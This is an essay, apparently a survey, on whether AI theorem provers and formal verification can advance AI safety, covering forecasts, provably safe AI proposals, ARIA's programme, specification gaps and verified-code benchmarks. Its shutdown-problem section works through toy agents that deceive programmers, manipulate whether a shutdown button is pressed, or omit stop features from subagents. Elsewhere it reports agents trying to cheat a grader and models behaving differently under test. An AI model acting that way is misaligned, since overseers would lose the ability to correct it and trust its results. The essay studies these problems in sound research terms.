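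How much this helps depends on premise 2, specifically on how much of the researchers' time goes into proofs. An instant prover would make the whole process about 1.7 times as fast if that share is 40%, and ten times as fast if it is 90%. Kosoy gives no figure, but she accepts that much of the work is a search for the right formalisation, and that better provers will stop helping once proof is no longer the bottleneck. My example suggests that these estimates of the speedup may be too low, though, because researchers who can test a definition in minutes will try more of them.

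Kosoy's conclusion is about a hypothetical project. She explicitly does not claim that proof-assistant work at a company like DeepMind is net positive, and she does not consider Alphabet, its parent, a responsible actor. A responsible project would keep its techniques and code private, guard against leaks, and perhaps offer the prover only to selected people. Critics replied that the techniques would spread to general-purpose models anyway. Cost is another obstacle, since few groups outside large companies could afford to train at AlphaProof's scale.

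### A period in which mathematics runs ahead

The case for faster theory is stronger if excellent provers arrive well before AI can do most other work. Jacob Hilton considers this plausible in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* (2025). He calls an AI "vastly superhuman" if it can take a problem for which a human mathematician could have found an informal proof in, say, ten years, and return a formal proof or disproof within a couple of hours. He thought such an AI was a serious possibility within four to eight years, or between about 2029 and 2033.

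His argument is:

1. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the results cheaply, as it did in board games.
2. Mathematics is such a field, and the remaining ingredients (automatic problem generation and reliable translation into formal language) look within reach.
3. Most jobs involve vague goals and slow feedback, and companies may need years to collect suitable training data.

Conclusion: for several years AI could far surpass people at mathematics while still doing worse than they do at most white-collar jobs.

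Premise 3 needs the most scrutiny, because without it there is no gap. Hilton supports it with a rough calculation. AI companies' revenue was then about 0.01% of world output, and OpenAI expected its own to grow tenfold in four years. If the industry grew at that rate for eight years, its revenue would reach about 1% of world output in 2033, still far from general automation. However, Hilton deliberately excludes the possibility that AI speeds up AI research, while considering it very salient on the relevant timescale. Such a speedup could close the gap quickly.

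He concludes that building superhuman mathematical AI is "mildly preferable" to other capability work. It should help defensive technology such as formal verification, and it could significantly speed up theoretical alignment research, his own field. But companies have strong reasons to build it whatever any one researcher does, and their discoveries along the way would help with other capabilities. His conclusion is about building such systems, so someone who finds it lukewarm could still be enthusiastic about using them once companies have built them.

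Yudhister Kumar made the case for using them in May 2026, as a numbered argument. In shortened form, with one supporting reason added as premise 4, it reads:

1. AI will probably be nearly superhuman at mathematics by the first quarter of 2027.
2. Its mathematical ability is improving much faster than its ability to automate AI research.
3. So for a time, people's ability to verify and understand models will grow faster than AI's ability to build better ones.
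4. Capability can advance by trying many things and keeping what works, whereas safety requires something that works every time. Cheap proof therefore favours safety.
5. If alignment turns out to be hard, guarantees will be especially valuable, and they are now easier to obtain.

People should take advantage of this period and build the tools and institutions needed to turn large amounts of computing power into mathematics that helps with safety.

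Kumar also cites an AI model's estimate that total investment in the organisations working on this was only $105–145 million, more than half of it from one British government programme.

To support premise 4, the most distinctive part of the argument, Kumar observes that theory has contributed little to deep learning in more than twenty years. A rare exception is muP, a method for carrying training settings over from small networks to large ones. But theorems took a lot of work to prove during that period, and capability researchers may find more uses for them if they become easy to prove.

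The argument depends most on premise 3, which doesn't follow from the two before it. A machine that can prove almost anything helps people understand a model only if they can state useful questions about the model precisely, and commenters replied that hardly any such questions exist yet. Kumar partly agrees and calls writing specifications a bottleneck, with ordinary software the easiest to specify and the properties of minds the hardest. Quick tests of a proposed definition could help most with problems in between, such as breaking a neural network down into circuits.

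### How the forecasts look in December 2026

A year ago the evidence for either forecast was much weaker. In late November 2025 Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, open for more than 30 years, in six hours. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reported that Thomas Bloom, who runs the catalogue of Erdős problems, compared the problem's difficulty to that of a competition problem. Terence Tao added that Erdős had left out a hypothesis in two of the three papers where he discussed it, which made the problem a consequence of a known result.

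The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis came less than a year later. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Levent Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, choosing which avenues to explore while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" in a note quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

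The hypothesis had gone unproved for more than 160 years, so it was almost certainly harder than Hilton's standard requires, which is a problem one mathematician could solve in ten. But the work took six weeks with an expert choosing the direction, while his standard allows only two hours alone. Mathematics seems to be advancing faster than he forecast. The other half of his forecast, about the wider economy, covers the years up to 2033 and can't be settled yet.

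Kumar's concrete forecast, which has a few months left to run, is that an OpenAI model will be a more efficient prover than almost any human expert on nearly any well-specified problem. A different company's model has proved one spectacular theorem, which makes the forecast more believable but doesn't show how reliable such models are on ordinary research problems. AlphaProof Nexus, using models from earlier in the year, failed on nearly all the Erdős problems it tried. I think the forecast is on track but unconfirmed.

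The Riemann proof also shows how the two aims differ. In International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician James Maynard notes that no human yet fully understands the proof, and Techno-Science reports that this includes Alpöge. A theorist who wants to improve a definition usually needs to know why a theorem holds, but someone who wants a guarantee can do without the explanation, as long as the theorem is the right one.

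### Proof as a condition for running AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that every powerful AI system come with a proof. They build on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. The computer checks the proof before running the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro would have AI discover the algorithm, write the code, and prove that the code meets its specification. People would write the specification with AI's help, but AI would have no part in writing the proof checker. Hardware would refuse to run any program without an acceptable proof.

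They apply this to the example of a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software would not produce a virus unless it could prove the virus safe for people. The DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety, and neither would the drones meant to spread the virus. Every check would have to fail for the attack to succeed.

Their argument has five premises:

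1. No AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible.
2. Simple programs can check proofs cheaply. The checker for Metamath, another proof system, takes only 300 lines of Python.
3. People can specify formally what an AI system must never do.
4. If a safety property has no proof, there is some way to violate it, and a hostile AI may find that way.
5. AI can turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that is suitable for proofs.

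Conclusion: running only AI that carries a proof is probably the only guaranteed way to keep control of it.

Whether the plan is feasible depends on premise 5. Tegmark and Omohundro think the inner workings of language models are too messy to verify easily, so they would train neural networks and then extract what the networks have learned as conventional software. They expect no loss of performance because they think a network's advantage lies in learning and disappears once the learning is done. They themselves call this part of the vision controversial. In 2023 they could cite rapid progress in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, but no language model that had been rewritten this way.

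The claim that this is the *only* path depends on premise 4, which is derived from Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. For a computer with finitely many states and a full formal description, the premise is correct, because either some sequence of steps leads to a forbidden state or a proof exists that none does. But the proof might be too long for anyone to find, so a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The proof would also apply only to the formal description, so it couldn't rule out an attack through something the description leaves out, such as a physical fault in the chip.

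One of their predictions has held up very well. They wrote in 2023 that automated theorem proving was probably about to undergo a revolution like the one machine learning had brought to other fields.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a broader framework, which also covers AI that remains a neural network nobody understands. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the paper's 17 authors, along with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by three components:

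- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. It must cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should err on the side of caution.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. Ideally, society decides through collective deliberation how much risk to allow.
- A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. It may supply a complete proof, an upper limit on the probability of failure, or an estimate that becomes accurate with more computation.

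The world model is included because most harms happen outside the computer. A proof about a program alone can show which outputs follow from which inputs, but not whether an output will hurt someone.

For example, a warehouse robot might be required never to move when a person is within one metre of it. In the world model, people move at up to two metres per second, the robot's sensors are accurate, and the robot takes half a second to stop, during which it travels at most half a metre. If the robot brakes whenever somebody comes within 2.5 metres, the person can cover one metre and the robot half a metre before it stops, so at least one metre remains between them. The verifier can prove this without any information about how the robot chooses its route. But if somebody runs towards the robot at six metres per second, they may collide even though the proof is valid, because the world model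 is wrong about how fast people move.

The model here allows people to make any movement below a certain speed, rather than predicting what they will do, and the verifier has to account for every such movement. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for human behaviour, which they doubt anyone can model both accurately and intelligibly. However, a model that allows too much may leave the robot unable to move at all.

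Set out in steps, the case for the framework is:

1. Developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to demonstrate a high degree of safety, as aircraft makers do.
2. Tests alone can't demonstrate it, because testers may miss a failure and the AI may behave differently when it detects a test.
3. A guarantee relative to a sound world model and specification can demonstrate it.
4. People can build sufficiently good world models and specifications, with AI's help.

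Conclusion: developers and researchers should pursue guaranteed safe AI.

To support premise 2, they cite ChatGPT, which testers had examined for months before its release. Users got around its safeguards within a day. The argument depends most on premise 4. The specification half raises all the problems of putting words like "harm" into formal language. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection to the world model that the world is too complex to model.

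Proponents first reply that a guarantee can account for the chance that the model is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, an ε of one in a million gives 99.9%, but an ε of one in a thousand gives only 37%. Using the formula requires knowing ε, which a prover can't supply.

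They also argue that if AI is capable enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, then accurate world models must be possible. I find this less convincing, because an AI could succeed with a good model of one route to its goal, while a safety guarantee needs a model that covers every route. And even if an AI can predict the world, people may not be able to audit the model it uses.

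Their remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That seems right, and it is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down, but stating the assumptions doesn't make them more likely to be true.

### What happened when a government funded the idea

The British programme that Kumar mentions is Safeguarded AI, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The plan in 2024 was to demonstrate useful AI with mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify what the AI does.

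ARIA had set aside £18 million for a non-profit to develop the specialised machine learning the plan required. In 2025 it cancelled that work and put the money into tools for writing and checking formal models instead. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every recent frontier model had exceeded his expectations, and that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon "by default".

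The political side of the plan did worse. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis of May 2026, that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. She has turned the programme towards making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. A gatekeeper is also much less useful if people can reach the same AI without going through it, and ARIA says that rapid progress has falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available.

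In the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI* page, from autumn 2026, ARIA invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team will attack what they build. This work is useful, but it aims to protect other systems from AI-assisted attacks, whereas the original plan was to put guarantees on the AI itself.

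The programme also funded theory. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a project by Kosoy, now closed, on a mathematical theory of learning for AI safety. But ARIA and Kosoy disagree sharply about who should get the tools. She would keep a powerful prover private, whereas Dalrymple said in the ARIA interview that he wanted to release the toolkit openly so that frontier AI companies could train their models on it. Companies would then produce better provers for everyone, including people with no interest in safety.

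Ammann writes that even with a reliable checker, how much AI can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, because AI will also help them write the models and specifications. As AI produces more of the proofs, trust in the results comes to depend on those documents, and the programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions in them.

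## The case that stating the problem is the hard part

Sceptics can accept that provers will soon be excellent and still expect them to help little with alignment. They worry about the specification gap, the difference between a formal statement and what its writers intended. A stronger prover doesn't narrow this gap, and people may trust a bad statement more once they have a proof of it. Kumar, who argued that making proofs easier to produce favours safety, partly agrees, and expects the specification gap to cause the vast majority of a near-superhuman prover's worthless output.

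### Precise questions and useful ones

Kaarel, one of the people who replied to Kumar, knows of basically no well-defined mathematical problem whose solution would help much with the arrival of very capable AI. Kaarel thinks other fields are similar, and that economists and physicists could also name very few precise problems whose solutions would excite them. Kaarel argues that most of the work of solving almost any scientific or philosophical problem is turning it into well-defined mathematics, and that nobody has a systematic method for doing this.

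Another commenter wrote that alignment needs "better conceptual insight" more than it needs further proof-based guarantees. An AI might be superhuman at proof and still poor at inventing mathematical concepts. The commenter thinks this weakness would be hard to notice because it would show up only in problems that the AI failed to solve and people eventually solved.

Kumar answered that making proofs easier to produce can speed up a field even when its formal statements capture only part of the problem. String theorists could test proposed axioms with far less effort, and moral philosophers could quickly derive what their theories imply. But Kumar conceded that such results are harder to interpret outside mathematics.

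The shortage that Kaarel describes is weaker evidence than it looks. If stating a problem is most of the work, people will solve most problems soon after stating them, and few precise problems will be open at any one time. Kaarel also allows that a single pivotal problem would be enough if someone could turn it into tractable mathematics.

Later in 2026 a mathematician opened a public collection of mathematical problems for AI safety, which grew out of more than 100 pages that Claude and GPT had generated. So precise questions are easy to produce, but a long list of them doesn't resolve Kaarel's doubt about whether the answers would matter.

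### Three classes of safety claim

Quinn Dougherty's essay *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification* divides the possible futures of AI safety into three cases. People may write down what safety means and find a version that software can work with (formally specifiable safety). They may write it down in mathematics or philosophy without finding such a version (informally specifiable safety). Or they may never manage to write it down at all (nonspecifiable safety). The essay is about the safety of AI as a whole, but the division also works for individual problems:

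- **Formally specifiable:** the software around an AI agent never lets it open a network connection that its operator has not approved. Engineers can define "connection" and "approved" in terms of the program's state.
- **Informally specifiable:** a machine's behaviour is, with very high probability, almost as valuable to people as the best behaviour possible on the same hardware. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sketches a theorem of this type in his book *Human Compatible*. A mathematician can write it down with a symbol for value, but nobody has a program that computes the value.
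- **Nonspecifiable, or so it seems today:** people do not gradually lose the ability to supervise the AI products they depend on. The harm would build up from the ordinary behaviour of many products, and there may be no single event for a specification to forbid.

The essay suggests that the line between the first two classes may depend on the available tools, since a claim can't be verified in practice if doing so takes ten times as much engineering effort. AI provers have greatly reduced that effort since the essay was written in 2021, so some claims have probably moved into the first class. Russell's theorem has not, because it lacks a definition of value.

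The essay also quotes Greg Anderson, a verification researcher, on what he calls a classic problem of the field. People are very confident in a system because they formally verified it, but if the specification left out some of the bad things that can happen, the system is less safe than they believe.

### Proofs about programs and facts about the world

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They did not guarantee that the landing would succeed, or even that the computer would not short-circuit. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an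 analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the total risk to software.

Even with complete rules, a prediction would also need data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is Tegmark and Omohundro's provably safe DNA synthesis machine. As he reads the proposal, a proof about a new virus would require simulating the virus in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The data would be just as hard to get. By 2024, Google scientists had spent years mapping about one millionth of a human brain.

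A commenter made the fair point that the proposal needs only narrower claims, such as that a synthesiser cannot make certain pathogens. A machine that compares every order with a list of dangerous sequences could come with a proof, since the claim is only about strings of letters. But the proof would not cover a pathogen missing from the list, and the original example was a virus that terrorists had designed with AI.

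Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but drew a different conclusion. He wrote that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design systems whose safety can be verified. He also disputed the premise about physics, arguing that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together describe everything in ordinary experience. Another commenter objected that engineers can't predict much from those laws directly, and instead use different approximations for each application and fill the gaps with measurements.

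Omohundro's reply works best for things that engineers build themselves. As a third commenter noted, a programmer could prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. It is much harder to prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database server through a series of innocent-looking requests. Stating that claim would require a description of every system the program might reach. Omohundro later explained that his main aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, which mostly requires claims of the easier sort.

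Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library that about a million developers use to test software. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He distinguishes four things: the properties people want, the specification, the program, and reality. The gap between each and the next is a substantial difficulty.

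He makes three objections. The first is that even neural networks with a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools. Treating a network's rounded numbers as exact real numbers would simplify the proof, but the result wouldn't apply to the network people run. This objection is about proving a property rather than stating it, so better provers and methods might weaken it.

His second objection would hold even if provers were perfect. He says the world model that Dalrymple and colleagues call for only moves the problem, because somebody still has to convince him that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He also thinks the DNA proposal would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

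Finally, he welcomes AI that writes verified software but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. He doesn't expect ordinary software to match machine learning at what machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will have to deal with the risks. He also doesn't think people can avoid the problem by building only tools, because a tool becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it for the best action and carries out the answer.

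### A worked example: the shutdown button

Corrigibility ought to be one of the easier alignment problems to state. As Nayebi (2026) explains, researchers who aim for it need only specify that the system remains open to correction, shutdown and modification, rather than all of human value.

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined an AI watched by a person ready to detonate explosives if it misbehaved. The AI could still misbehave if it first took control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong asked what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the detonation.

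Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, worked this out for a very simple agent. The agent takes an action a₁. The programmers then either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent sees which. It then takes a final action a₂. The programmers have a utility function U_N, a number for how well normal work went, which may contain mistakes. They also have a function U_S that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two into a function U that meets five demands:

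1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

The obvious method, using U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, can give the agent an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose honest work is worth 10, a shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent then expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If deceiving the programmers would reduce the value of its work to 9 but cut the chance of a press to 10%, it would expect 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, so it deceives them. If a shutdown were worth 20, the agent would instead have an incentive to provoke one.

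Utility indifference adds a correction f to the value of a shutdown:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button
U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does
f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

Here E[U_N | no press; a₁] is the value of U_N that the agent expects if it takes action a₁ and nobody presses the button. In the example, f is 10 − 2 = 8 for honest work, so a shutdown is now worth 2 + 8 = 10, the same as carrying on. For deception, f is 9 − 2 = 7 and both outcomes are worth 9, so the agent prefers honest work.

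The same holds for any action. With or without a press, the expected value of U is E[U_N | no press; a₁], so the probability of a press makes no difference to it. Soares and colleagues use this to prove that the agent will not give up any U_N to change that probability. They also prove that after a press the agent chooses whichever final action scores highest on U_S. Both proofs take a few lines of algebra, and a modern prover would handle them easily.

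The first theorem seems to express demands 2 and 3, but the agent violates both. Suppose U_N is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, which doesn't change the odds of heads. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press; a₁] is 10. The correction f makes a shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 from building the arm and builds it.

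An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that people press the button. If people tended to press it after what the agent considers good news, the agent would have an incentive to change that tendency.

The theorem doesn't cover this case because of how the paper defined manipulation. Soares and colleagues considered actions that change the probability of a press while lowering U_N. The arm changes the probability, but by the agent's calculation it raises the expected value from 5 to 10. They warned that the definition was neither necessary nor sufficient. For example, an agent might take extra care to make a new subagent obedient, and the programmers might be reassured and leave the button alone. That meets the definition, though nobody would call it manipulation.

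The agent also fails demand 4. Suppose it is writing software for construction machines, and including a feature that stops them when someone presses the button lowers U_N by 0.01. Without the feature, U_S is 1,000 lower after a press because the machines keep running, but f rises by enough to cancel the loss. The agent expects 10 without the feature and 9.99 with it, so it leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however small the reduction in U_N and however large the loss in U_S.

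All of this assumes that the programmers already have a good U_S, an assumption Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. If an agent is halfway through constructing a building when someone presses the shutdown button, it might endanger people by stopping its machinery at once. If the agent has to take the building down first, parts of the agent must keep running for days.

### Whether cheap proof would have helped

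Kumar's reply is quite strong here. If someone had written these demands in code in 2015, a computer could have searched thousands of tiny worlds for an agent that acts to make a press more likely, and it would probably have found the arm quickly. In a comment on *High Impact Careers in Formal Verification*, a researcher who works on testing tools similarly argues that writing safety properties in code is useful even without proofs, because it clears up confusion and lets a computer look for counterexamples. Another commenter reports that Amazon's engineers use the specification language TLA+ this way, to check designs rather than finished programs.

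But the search would also return harmless cases, such as an agent that makes a press more likely by honestly reporting its own fault. A person would have to distinguish that from building the arm. A search also couldn't resolve the conflict between demands 4 and 5. The programmers have to decide how much useful work an agent should give up to keep its shutdown system intact. If they answer "any amount", the agent may spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

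Later researchers kept the same demands but used different mathematics. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) and many other papers restate the demands. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe a repair called causal indifference, which calculates the agent's utility as if something outside its control had decided whether the button is pressed. Such an agent has a reason to build obedient subagents, but no reason to keep its overseer properly informed.

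Carey and Everitt's own definition, shutdown instructability, has three conditions:

- The agent always shuts down when the human asks.
- The agent ensures that the human is vigilant, which means that the human asks whenever carrying on would be worse, on the available information, than shutting down.
- A shutdown never leaves the human worse off than a neutral level, on average.

They added the last condition because an agent could otherwise make itself so indispensable that nobody would want to switch it off. They prove that any agent meeting all three conditions leaves the human, on average, no worse off than the neutral level. But they point out that such an agent could still cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The conditions also refer to the human's utility, so applying them to a real system would require an estimate of what that person values.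 They found no algorithm that made agents accept correction in all the plausible toy examples.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), also by Nayebi, claims more. The agent has five separate utility functions, which in order of priority cover deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task. One theorem establishes exact corrigibility in a single round of an off-switch game. Another, for agents that create further agents, limits the probability of a safety violation, provided that the agent has learned each function to within a small average error. This is real progress on demand 4, but it requires someone to supply an accurate measure of truthfulness.

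The demands are still in dispute. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops demand 3 because it may be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe. He also questions what some of the theorems show. Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to get when the button isn't pressed. The proof assumes that the agent cares only about what follows, not about how it treated the button. Thorstad notes that some natural solutions don't make this assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which drops what it finds on a walk when he asks, even though it would rather eat it.

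In more than ten years of work on the shutdown problem, the hard part has been deciding what to prove, much as Kaarel would predict. None of these disputes is about whether a proof is correct. The theorems were still useful because they exposed flaws in each definition, which led to better ones. Faster proofs would have shortened that process, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Where the two sides part

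Both sides agree that people can formally state useful properties of ordinary software, but they disagree about how much further formal statements can go. Omohundro would extend them by building new systems around properties that people can state, while Kaarel and Hatfield-Dodds think the most important questions are about minds and a world that nobody designed to be described formally. The shutdown problem is an intermediate case because it has several precise definitions but no agreement on which one is right.

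Dougherty and Omohundro also differ on how useful it is to solve a formally stated problem. Dougherty asks advocates to describe a threat in which the outcome depends on whether a program meets its specification. Omohundro can do this for infrastructure, where one bug may let an attacker in. Describing such a threat for an AI's goals is harder, since a proof about a simplified agent may not apply to a neural network.

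Another disagreement is over whether a checked target holds up when an agent searches hard for ways around it. Advocates can say that a theorem covers every action in its model, including those no tester would think of. Soares and colleagues, however, argue in discussing penalties for deception that an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers will look for ways to influence them that fall outside the formal definition of deception. The same worry applies to Nayebi's theorem about agents that create other agents, because a small average error still allows large errors in rare situations, and an agent that searches hard for high utility may seek those situations out.

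Finally, they disagree about whether it matters that the prover is narrow. Hobson counts it as a safety feature that a logic-only prover has no information about people. If the sceptics are right that stating the problem is the hard part, this is also a serious handicap, because such a prover can't help much in working out what people meant. A general-purpose model could help, but people would then be relying on its judgement for the one part of the work that the proof checker can't verify.

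## Proving that software and neural networks meet a specification

Ordinary software is the least disputed case, so it best shows what a proof does and doesn't provide. Tools for software and neural networks both turn a claim about a system into formulas and pass them to a solver, a program that tries to prove or refute them automatically.

### From a program to formulas

Suppose a company lets an AI agent make purchases up to a fixed limit. This function keeps the running total:

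```python
def charge(spent, amount, limit):
    # requires: spent <= limit
    # ensures:  result <= limit
    if spent + amount <= limit:
        return spent + amount      # accept the purchase
    else:
        return spent               # refuse it
```

The two comments at the top are the specification. The "requires" line is an assumption about the inputs, and the "ensures" line is the property to prove.

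A verification tool follows each path through the function, collects the facts that hold on that path, and asks whether the "ensures" line follows from them. This function has two paths, which give two verification conditions:

1. If spent ≤ limit and spent + amount ≤ limit, then spent + amount ≤ limit.
2. If spent ≤ limit and spent + amount > limit, then spent ≤ limit.

In both formulas the conclusion is also one of the assumptions, so a solver proves them immediately. The recorded total can never exceed the limit, whatever the agent asks for.

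The agent can still overspend. Suppose the limit is $100 and the agent has already spent all of it. It submits a purchase of −$500, which the function accepts because 100 − 500 is below the limit. The recorded total falls to −$400, so the agent can spend another $500. It will then have spent $600, even though every recorded total was within the limit. The proof is correct, but the specification doesn't mention negative amounts.

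A designer who thought of this could add that the total must never fall. The first path would then also require spent ≤ spent + amount, and the solver would return a counterexample such as amount = −500. One repair is to add "amount ≥ 0" to the "requires" line. The tool then has to prove that the amount is nonnegative at every call to `charge`, so a fix to one function creates new conditions for all the code that uses it.

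Loops are harder to verify because a tool can't follow every possible number of repetitions. Somebody has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. For a loop that charges a list of purchases, "spent ≤ limit" would be enough. Invariants for real programs are often much harder to find.

Frama-C, a widely used tool for checking C programs, relies on automatic solvers to prove verification conditions. When the solvers fail, people have to add hints. In *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions*, Xu, Luan and colleagues (2026) report that one linked-list library needed about 600 lines of hints, nearly as many as in the library's own code. To test whether language models could do this work, they collected 600 conditions, half of them from real C programs that include parts of the Linux kernel, and removed the hints people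 had written.

The best model proved 2.08% of the conditions on its first attempt. Conventional solvers proved 22%, but Xu and colleagues chose the conditions to give a result in that range, so the figure means little by itself. The models tested were also well behind those of late 2026.

### How well AI writes verified code

A verified program consists of an implementation, a specification and a proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark based on classical algorithms, explains that the amount of proof the programmer has to write depends on the language. In Dafny and in Verus, which verifies Rust code, the programmer writes hints beside the code and a solver fills in the rest. In Lean, the programmer builds the proof with tactics.

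Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof. They call this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes unverified code from a description in English. Their collection has 12,504 specifications, though they left the faulty ones out of the experiments and reported one large set of weak ones separately. Nine models had five attempts at most tasks and saw the error messages after each failure:

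| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues suspect that the Lean scores are low because the models learned Lean mostly from mathematics. They inspected a sample of the successes by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and a further 15% were poor translations from another language. The models sometimes met the weak specifications with trivial programs, which are correct responses to the task as written.

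These tasks came with a specification, but two other benchmarks from 2025 also require the model to write one from an English description. *VERINA* (2025) tests how well models write code, specifications and proofs in Lean, separately or together. Between them, the nine models Bursuc tested solved about a quarter of VERINA's 189 tasks when given the specifications.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 small programming problems. The model must write a specification without seeing the reference version, then prove in Lean that the two are equivalent. It must also write a program and prove that it meets the reference specification. The best methods in the original paper completed one problem.

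A year later, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three newer coding agents on the same problems. The best agent completed 59 under CLEVER's own rules. The agents also flagged many reference specifications as wrong, and the audit concluded that 80 of the 161 were. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

Some of the errors are tiny, such as using "and" where the specification needed "if … then", which happened in 15 problems. For example, a specification for a square-root function might require that, for every number n, n is at least zero *and* the result squared is n. No program can meet this, because the first half is false when n is −1. The correct version is "if n is at least zero, then the result squared is n". Two other problems, which the audit counted separately, required solving an open mathematical conjecture.

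Trying to prove programs correct exposed only about half of the bad specifications. For many of the others, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the faulty specification. The strongest agent did this 34 times. This happened more often when the mistake weakened the specification, as with the altered definition of "even".

For 13 more problems, the English description had two defensible readings, and the agents chose a different one from the reference. When the agents could use their own specifications, the best one completed 96.2% of the problems that were possible. That figure depends on the agents' judgement of which specifications were reasonable, though Sosso and colleagues inspected the results. So by 2026 AI could write small programs and prove them correct very reliably, and the main source of error had become the specifications.

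### Whole repositories

Real software has many parts that depend on one another. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) translated 43 existing projects into Lean and asked agents to write the code and prove 2,705 specifications. One of the simpler specifications, from a bank example, requires a new account to have a balance of zero. A program could meet it and still empty every other account whenever someone opens a new one, so each project needs many specifications.

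The best agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications within 90 minutes per project but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. The specifications it failed to prove tended to depend on the same few missing invariants. In the unfinished projects, the grader rejected 14% of the unproved specifications because the agent had tried to cheat. Across all the agents, specifications that required an output to account for every relevant input were the hardest, with a failure rate of 47.1%. This is a bad sign for safety, where people usually want to know that a system handles every case.

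Ye and colleagues also let agents submit a proof that a specification was impossible to meet. This exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed, though it can't expose a specification that is too weak.

In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. The agents then proved all 250 specifications in those cases, up from the 201 they had proved with the original algorithms. Engineers who want verified software often accept a similar loss of efficiency.

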